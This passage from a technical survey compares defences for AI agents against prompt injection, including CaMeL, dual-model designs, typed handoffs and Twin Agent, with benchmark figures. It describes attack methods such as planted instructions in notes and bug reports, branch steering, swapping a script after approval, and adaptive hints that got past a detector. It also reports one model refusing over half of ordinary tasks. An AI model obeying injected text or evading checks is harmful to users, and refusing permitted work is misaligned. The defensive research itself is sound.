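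All of these attacks used handwritten phrases. The researchers did not test attacks that an algorithm refines by repeated trial. To test an attacker who knows about the visor, they used text telling the visor to skip its check. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which adapted attacks broke eight defences more than half the time.

Browsers and coding agents now use similar checks. In Chrome, Google uses a model isolated from untrusted content to vet the browser agent's actions. Anthropic pairs the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with a scanner that does read untrusted text and adds a warning to the context if the text looks like an attack. An attacker who fooled the scanner would avoid the warning but still have to get the action past the classifier.

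### Measuring security against usefulness

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured what each layer of a checker contributes. The design, from September 2026, applies an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. A planner drafts each action, a gate with 17 fixed rules judges it, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the records. Jing tried 117 workable ways of disguising a forbidden command, such as writing a file's location in an unusual form, along with 54 legitimate tasks:

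| Configuration | Disguised commands permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full checker | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full checker with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounted for the largest late gain in security and all of the loss in usefulness. The refusals occurred because the gate allowed writes to temporary folders that the sandbox blocked. The figures in the last row come mainly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 had an effect, which is close to the simulated rate. However, these were not the same five attacks that the simulation had predicted. In one case, the sandbox let a command delete a file on a different drive.

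Three language models that Jing merely instructed to seek approval before dangerous actions did far worse, permitting 90 to 100% of a sample of the disguised commands. These figures count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request, so a model with an attentive user would do better. When given the same case five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 49 to 71% of cases.

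Testing also showed that an agent could get a script approved, replace its contents and then have the executor run the new version. Jing tied each approval to a hash of the exact file, and the executor recomputes the hash just before running the file. With this change, the system blocked 90% of such tampering, up from 61%. The change also addresses the problem with Cohen's proposal for approving hooks, where the agent could rewrite the script after approval.

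Jing tested commands on one Windows computer, so the percentages don't carry over to email or banking. How much the sandbox contributed is still a concern there, because no sandbox limits what a call to an online service can do. The nearest equivalent is a limit set by the service, such as a credential that permits reading mail but not sending it.

### Rules written before the task

Fixed rules on tool use suit a general-purpose assistant poorly, because the right rule depends on the task. Tiffany and colleagues use the example of a tool that sends money. The assistant needs it when the user wants to refund someone, but using it while summarising an inbox would be theft. A fixed rule must either allow the tool during the summary, which leaves it open to attack, or make refunds impossible.

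These checks can greatly reduce the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes. In *ActGov* (2026), an agent completed 77% of ordinary tasks with no defence, 60% under a policy built from similar tasks, and 10% under a policy built from a different benchmark.

Rules about information flow have a related problem called label creep. Once an agent reads something sensitive or untrusted, everything it produces carries the label, and the system blocks more and more of its later calls. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks spread over several agents. Letting agents communicate directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them slowed the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. They conclude that designers also need a safe way to remove labels. SEAgent clears its graph after each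 request, which limits the spread between requests but not within one. If the bug-fixing assistant's editing tool counted as moderately sensitive, the assistant would run into label creep at once, as it would under Biba's low-water mark policy.

Ji and colleagues reply that attribute-based rules cover a new tool as soon as someone labels it, and that a policy can have the system ask the user instead of refusing. *Kairos* (2026) proposes delaying the decision on uncertain actions. The system can keep a changed file in a staging area, then approve or discard it after a later check. It can also delay an email, but it can't recall one it has sent.

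Sapien, a system by Tiffany and colleagues, uses a separate policy for each request instead of rules that fit every task. As in Progent, a model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it. The model receives only the user's words and the tools' documentation, and its policies can depend on what the agent has already done. For the refund, the agent must first list recent transactions. It may then send money only to someone who sent a payment in the past week, and only in an amount that appears among that week's payments. For a request to summarise the inbox, the policy allows no payments.

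Agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents. Even if an attacker controlled the agent completely, the policies ruled out 93 to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62 to 85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. But a vague request produces a broad policy. And when the user's request leaves the details to another source, such as a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched that source. For the bug-fixing assistant, the source would be the bug report, so a stranger's text would help determine what the assistant may do.

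## The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

In Sapien, a model that has seen only the user's words writes the policy, but the agent still reads outside text, such as emails and web pages, and chooses each action. An older approach prevents any model that has read outside text from choosing actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and Willison expects it could "go rogue at any moment".

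Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes results between the models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps run like this:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores the text under a name, VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual text and stores the summary as VAR2.
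3. The privileged model asks the controller to show the user VAR2. The controller fills in the summary and displays it.

The privileged model works with the names but can't read the content they refer to. If the email being summarized contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write a bad summary. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model picks an answer from a fixed list and the controller checks the answer before passing it to the privileged model.

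Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if even one mistake in the controller lets outside text reach the privileged model. A user who pastes a stranger's text into a request also sends it straight to the privileged model. And a hostile summary might still persuade the user to do something harmful, such as copying private data into a website.

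### The address in the meeting notes

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reports a further weakness. In its example, which Willison (2025) discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that the notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

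The privileged model can plan this task without reading the notes, but it needs the quarantined model to extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes could get the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model would then make the tool calls it planned but send the document to the attacker, without having seen the malicious text.

DeepMind's CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a way to track values. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before the system fetches any outside data. A custom interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools, confining the code and tracking the data as it does so.

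The interpreter attaches two labels to each value, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but the labels describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities gave a program the right to use a file. Parts of the same item can have different labels. A calendar event's readers might be the user and the invitees, and its description might count as trusted only if the user wrote it. When the program computes a new value, the interpreter records which values it was computed from, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is untrusted too.

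Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies it. For Bob's document, the program has five steps:

| Step | What the program fixes in advance | What hostile text in the notes could change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | The tool and the search | Nothing |
| Extract the document's name | The question to the quarantined model | The name |
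| Extract Bob's address | The question to the quarantined model | The address |
| Fetch the document | The tool | Which document it fetches |
| Send the document | The tool, and that it sends one email | The recipient and the attachment |

Suppose the policy lets the assistant send a document only to an address the user supplied or to someone who already has access to the document. If the notes contain the attacker's address, neither condition holds, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. But if Bob requested the document because he has no access to it, the policy also stops the legitimate email. The policy wouldn't stop the attacker from getting the wrong document sent to Bob, as long as Bob has access to it.

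### What CaMeL guarantees

Planning first guarantees control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as confining an agent to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program that specifies which tool runs next for any results the earlier calls return. Outside text therefore can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain.

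The content of the data has no such protection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, because the user named the boss, but it can change the email's text. CaMeL's policies limit where data may go, but they can't determine whether a summary is accurate.

Outside text can also influence which part of the program runs. If the program sends one message when an invoice is overdue and another when it is not, a false date on the invoice can make it send the wrong one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because the user's request produced both branches.

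The guarantee is therefore only as strict as the program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies turned off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program in which the file's contents could trigger a call to any of the tools. Two attacks succeeded this way without departing from the program.

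Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how the interpreter tracks values. When a program changes a variable only if some secret condition holds, the interpreter labels the variable only if that branch runs. Otherwise the variable stays unlabelled, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. An untrusted value could also count as trusted once it was inserted into a piece of text. An attacker who controls only outside data can't write such code into the plan, but the privileged model might write it by accident.

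Another gap is that when a program fails, the privileged model writes a new one that depends on error messages from the last attempt. CaMeL censors those messages to keep outside text away from the privileged model, but the retry loop is outside the interpreter, so nothing tracks what passes through it. CaMeL also has no formal proof, and its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter has proofs in Lean.

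### Testing on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. An agent gets 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying the bill described in a file. The benchmark pairs these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker, and plants the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read. This gives 629 test cases with attacks.

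Ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the final state of the mailbox, bank account or other data to decide whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge too.

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to the June 2025 revision of the CaMeL paper. Garby and colleagues explain the two attacks that still counted as successes in that paper's evaluation. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had altered. CaMeL's designers consider that case outside the system's scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

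Later tests showed the same strong security but a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL's published code in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues repeated the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. With policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, it completed 18 with each model, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished.

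Nikolaou and colleagues' results help explain the losses. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, they ran all 97 tasks without attacks. CaMeL completed 49, its policies blocked 26, and in the other 22 the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model might write better programs, but the policies would still block forbidden flows of data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL with undefended agents on five models of differing ability. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinating agent, gave each agent its own copy of CaMeL and turned policies off, so their figures show the effect of separation alone:

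| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and in large tests adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model tried. Fable 5's low attack success rate may also be due to its refusals, since it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when there was no attack.

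### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL has to plan before it reads any data, which works for the task with Bob's document because the user has already described the steps. Like ACE, which also plans first, CaMeL is a poor fit for the bug-fixing assistant. The privileged model could write a program that searches for files named in the bug report, but it can't plan every repair in advance. Even for simple tasks, it has to write the code that handles a tool's output before the tool runs, so developers must document the exact format of each tool's results.

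One response is to plan for many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model writes a program with many checks, such as whether a login page is visible, and a branch for each result. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

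All those branches give an attacker more ways to steer the agent. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Since the program included a step for dismissing cookie notices, the agent clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click can dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

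Another reply is to let the agent read data and then plan again, with every new program subject to the same rules. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes programs in Haskell, whose compiler can reject a program that would break a policy. A program can look at a search result and then call the model again with that result in its prompt. The new call's limits can be tighter than the old one's but never looser. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach in Scala. Hostile text can influence the agent in both systems, so security depends entirely on the rules the compiler enforces.

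This flexibility adds little when policies are enforced. Garby and colleagues report that the Haskell system completed 8 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with policies, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Without policies, the Haskell system completed 15. Most of the loss on these tasks therefore comes from the policies rather than from planning in advance.

Google credits the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for the isolated model that vets the actions of Chrome's browser agent. Chrome's main planning model still reads the web page, however. This lets the agent react to the page's content, but it also means the design doesn't have CaMeL's control-flow guarantee.

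### Writing policies and approving exceptions

CaMeL's designers list the need to write and maintain policies among the system's limitations, and Willison is nervous about any design that requires end users to think about security policies. Developers could supply good defaults for common tools, as CaMeL's designers did for AgentDojo, but a company's own tools and sharing rules need their own policies.

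The language of the policies also matters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues for replacing the restricted Python with a language designed for security, in which the labels are part of the type system. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a CaMeL policy examines one tool call at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule about the whole task. A company might require its security agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. In the temporal logic that CaMeLoT uses, the rule is

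**AG**(*ticket opened* ⇒ **AF** *ticket resolved or escalated*)

where **AG** means "at every point on every path through the program" and **AF** means "eventually, on every path". CaMeLoT translates the program into a set of states and checks the rule before any tool runs. If the rule fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the program. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows the additional coverage but not how often agents break such rules.

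When a policy can't approve a call, CaMeL can ask the user. For Bob's document, asking helps if the user knows Bob's address and reads the one on the screen. But looking up an address in a document is a common request, so CaMeL would ask often and could cause the approval fatigue that Anthropic observed with Claude Code.

Garby and colleagues reduce the number of questions by letting the privileged model approve exceptions in advance. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program in an artificial environment, where it can correct errors without reading real data. The program can allow a particular untrusted value into a sensitive call, such as a payment to the account named in a certain file. The model sets this exception before it reads any outside text, and the exception is visible in the program.

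With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks against Randori succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the option to approve exceptions, Randori blocked that attack but also couldn't complete the legitimate version of the task.

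### When one agent instructs another

Separation can also fail when two protected agents interact. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent read a database, a third sent messages, and all three ran CaMeL without policies. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

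The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, and that agent's privileged model treated the whole request as the user's words. The model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker. The fault resembles the one Fei and colleagues found in compaction, where a stranger's text ended up in the position of a user message.

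Multi-CaMeL, the proposed repair, splits each request into two parts. One contains instructions, which the interpreter rejects if any of them depend on a tool's output. The other contains data that the receiving agent's privileged model can refer to by name but can't read, as in Willison's original design. No attack succeeded against this version. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, which suggests that the restrictions hinder models less when they are better at programming.

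### The 2025 catalogue of patterns

Many assistants don't need a program with branches and labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which restrict agents in different ways:

- *Action selector*: the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service assistant could use this to direct people to the right settings page.
- *Plan then execute*: the model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads outside data. The data can affect the contents of later calls but can't add new ones.
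- *Map-reduce*: a separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A later step combines the answers, so one hostile document can't affect how the system reads the others.
- *Dual model*: this is Willison's design, with a privileged and a quarantined model.
- *Code then execute*: the privileged model writes a program, as in CaMeL.
- *Context minimisation*: the system removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose. If a customer tries to talk a sales assistant into a discount, the assistant turns the request into a database query and no longer has the customer's words when it writes the reply.

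The last pattern covers a case that CaMeL does not, because CaMeL trusts whatever the user types. The others differ mainly in how much an agent can do after it has read outside text. For a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the dual-model pattern with strict limits on what the quarantined model may return. The agent could then use a third-party code library based on a formal description of its functions, but it would lose the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

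## Type-directed separation and Twin Agent

Strict separation keeps the bug-fixing assistant safe but stops it from doing its job. If the privileged model receives nothing from the bug report, it has to guess what is wrong in a project that may have thousands of files. *Trident* (2026) measured this loss on 45 tasks, and in nearly all of them part of the plan depends on outside text. CaMeL completed fewer than one in ten, even without an attack. The model that reads the report has to return something to the privileged model, and whatever it returns gives the report's author some influence over the repair.

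### Restricted types

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, not free text. The model can return several values at once, which they call a handoff. They cap the length of any list it returns, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

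Their bug-fixing agent, first described in September 2025 and since revised, works like this:

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores its own copy of the project. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three estimates of the size of the repair, and a list of suspicious regions of code. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as code that may contain the bug or a test that covers it.
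2. Ordinary code replaces each file number with the file's path, using an index it built before the run.
3. A planner that has seen these values and a clean copy of the project, but not the report, writes three repair plans in plain language.
4. A quarantined judge that has read the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The privileged agent receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and repairs a clean copy of the project.

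If the report contains a request for a back door, the quarantined agent may well add one to its own copy of the code. But the handoff has no field for passing on the request, and the quarantined agent's copy is never used as the patch.

### Counting what a value can carry

A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a region's role, chosen from eight options, at most three. Costa, Köpf and colleagues had proposed ranking types by this capacity in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), so that a security policy could accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text but reject a sentence from the same text.

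In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a bug-fixing handoff with five regions could carry about 170 bits, as much as 26 typed characters. The category carries up to 5.7 bits, the size of the repair 1.6, and each region 33, of which the file number and the two line numbers account for about 10 apiece. An attacker would find those bits hard to use as an instruction, because the privileged agent reads them as locations in the code.

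*Trident* turns the count into a limit that a program enforces. Its planning model never reads untrusted text, and a monitor counts every typed answer against a bit budget for the whole task. The monitor also counts one bit whenever an attacker could affect whether a step succeeds. With a total budget of *B* bits and everything else held fixed, the attacker can choose among at most 2^*B* sequences of visible actions. This bound has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

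This limit is weak in practice. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for success signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. Capping each budget at 32 bits made little difference with GPT-4.1 when the user approved every request. Estimated attack success fell from 4.1% to 3.1%, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. Trident's policies and its requests for user approval provided most of the protection. No attack on these tasks succeeded if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action.

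### False values

A small budget doesn't prevent harm, because one bit is enough to choose between a safe action and a dangerous one. A stranger could report a fault in a correct login check, and the quarantined agent might return the right file and lines, with the category for faulty conditions. The privileged agent might then weaken the check while trying to repair it. It can read the code and run the tests, which may expose the mistake, but the handoff contains no sign that the report was false. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from the attacks they try to stop.

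Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested attacks that use only false data. The attacks steered the screen-operating version of CaMeL into a harmful branch in 87.8% of 74 configurations and misled an undefended agent in 90.5%. Their design, COBRA, fixes in advance which parameters and destinations each branch may use. It reduced attack success to 0% and retained 97% utility on ordinary tasks.

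### Three case studies

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without typed handoffs. In the shopping test, a hostile product review was written to stop the agent from buying the product. In the calendar test, the person invited to a meeting tried to obtain the user's private appointments. In the bug-fixing test, the bug report also included a request for an unrelated file.

| Agent and model | What crosses | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: typed | Attacks that succeeded: undefended | Attacks that succeeded: typed |
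|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | Times from a fixed set of slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Category, size of repair, code regions | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost no performance because a score or a time slot holds nearly everything they need. The shopping agent also takes the median of the scores, so one hostile review has little effect. The bug-fixing agent was tested on 180 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source Python projects. It lost a third of its successes, which the researchers attribute to explanations in the reports that could not fit in any field.

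A developer doesn't have to choose every field in advance. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide strangers' text on a web page behind labelled placeholders. The agent can then ask a quarantined model any question about a placeholder and choose the type of the answer. Typed answers were enough for most of 41 tasks on the software platform GitLab, but not for questions such as which new feature an issue requests. The agent performed as well as an undefended one only when it could also ask for text, which the user had to approve first.

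### Prompt Flow Integrity

An earlier design also relied on the user to let text through. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, March 2025) divides the work between a trusted agent with all the user's rights and an untrusted agent with very few. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the untrusted agent can have some tools, such as web search or a sandboxed command line.

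As in Willison's design, though, the trusted agent sees only references to untrusted data and to the answers it gets about that data. Ordinary code alerts the user in two situations:

- The trusted agent is about to use untrusted data in its final answer or in an action that the untrusted agent has no right to take.
- The trusted agent asks to read untrusted text so that it can follow it or decide what to do next.

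For the bug-fixing assistant, the second alert would show the maintainer the text taken from the report. If the maintainer approves, that text enters the trusted agent's context unchanged, with no limit on what it can contain. The protection then depends on the maintainer noticing the hostile paragraph.

Kim and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed without any attack succeeding. With GPT-4o, the defense raised this share from 12.4% to 61.9% on a modified version of AgentDojo, and from 0% to 68.4% on 19 command-line tasks, most of them written by the researchers. If attacks are ignored, the undefended agent completed more tasks in both settings (81.4% and 89.5%). Most of the lost tasks failed because the trusted agent misused references or asked poor questions, so a model trained to work with references might recover some of them.

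No attack succeeded against any of the four models tested. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the system alerted the user, so the result assumes that the user always refuses. Users would see about 1.5 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.1 if the agent asked before every tool call. The cost of running the models nearly doubled on AgentDojo and almost quadrupled on the command-line tasks.

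### Twin Agent's hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) returns to letting free text cross to the privileged agent without approval, but only in very small amounts. The design borrows from video compression, which saves space by storing only how a frame differs from a prediction. The privileged agent can already read the project and remember its own work, so it needs only the information it is missing for its next step.

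In the bug-fixing version, each step runs like this:

1. The Explore Agent reads the bug report, the project and everything the Safe Agent has done so far. It can't execute anything.
2. It may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters. For a crash in a calendar program, the hint might be that the crash affects only dates without a year.
3. A language model checks the hint for signs of prompt injection, and the harness blocks it if the check finds any.
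4. The Safe Agent, which never sees the report, treats the hint as untrusted background and runs its next command. Both agents see the output.

Let *A*(*H*) be the action the Safe Agent takes after receiving hint *H*, and let *A*\* be the action an undefended agent would take after reading everything. The ideal hint solves

minimise *D*(*A*(*H*), *A*\*) subject to length(*H*) ≤ *b*

where *D* measures how much the two actions differ and *b* is the length limit. Nothing in the system computes this minimum. The Explore Agent's instructions simply ask it to send whatever relevant information the Safe Agent lacks.

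Hu and colleagues compared Twin Agent with undefended agents, with CaMeL, and with a strict dual-agent design that returns nothing to the privileged side. They used 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, the AgentDojo tasks, and 60 customer-management and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, a platform for attacking agents in simulated workplaces:

| Benchmark and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
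|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict dual | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin | 93.3% | 3.3% |

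The SWE-bench result is the most useful for the bug-fixing assistant. Twin Agent fixed as many bugs as the undefended agent, whereas typed handoffs reduced successes by a third with the same model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different bugs. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent did much worse on the Slack tasks than on average, with completion falling from 90.5% to 66.7%. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts at a program instead of the usual ten, which put it at some disadvantage. They give its usual score as about 35%.

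### A measured result

Hu and colleagues call Twin Agent secure by design but acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee. Its safety depends on their observation that usually only long injections work on the newest models. A short hint would have to get past the detector and also manipulate the Safe Agent. But a 100-character hint, unlike a typed handoff, can easily hold a complete instruction. The limit also applies to each hint separately, so a hijacked Explore Agent could send up to 5,000 characters over 50 steps.

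Hu and colleagues tested the assumption with an attacker who knew the design. An automated search produced hints meant to persuade the Safe Agent, and the bug report included instructions for the Explore Agent to pass them on. The Explore Agent complied every time. Hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those (4.7% of the total) the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action. When the researchers ran the 11 tasks five more times each, no attack succeeded. Success therefore seems to depend partly on chance, so an attacker who can file many reports might still succeed.

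The evaluation did not include attacks optimised over several steps, because of the cost, so 4.7% isn't an upper limit. Longer hints improved the agent's work but also made attacks more successful. A developer can choose the hint length, but would have to measure this trade-off again after changing the model.

### What each design needs for a new task

| Design | What may cross | What the design guarantees | Work for a new kind of task |
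|---|---|---|---|
| Type-directed separation | Numbers, yes-or-no answers and listed choices | No free text from the untrusted source reaches the privileged agent | Design and test the fields |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | References, and any text the user approves | Text from sources marked untrusted reaches the trusted agent only with the user's approval | Set each tool's rights and decide which sources to trust |
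| Twin Agent | Up to 100 or 200 characters of text per hint | Only the length limit | Choose the limit and adapt the agents' instructions |

Jacob and colleagues tested extensively on a separate set of 52 bugs before choosing their fields. Kim and colleagues reviewed 75 tools by hand and wrote lists of trusted sources, which included every website with a .gov or .edu address. Text from those sites goes straight to the trusted agent, so a hostile comment on a university's page would not trigger an alert. Twin Agent keeps the undefended agent's workflow, and Hu and colleagues moved it between very different benchmarks with few changes. It costs about twice as much to run as the undefended bug-fixing agent.

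Each design also depends on someone correctly deciding which text is untrusted. Both bug-fixing agents treat the bug report as untrusted and the project as trusted. If the project already contains a stranger's instruction, such as in a comment from an earlier contribution, the privileged agent will read it directly.
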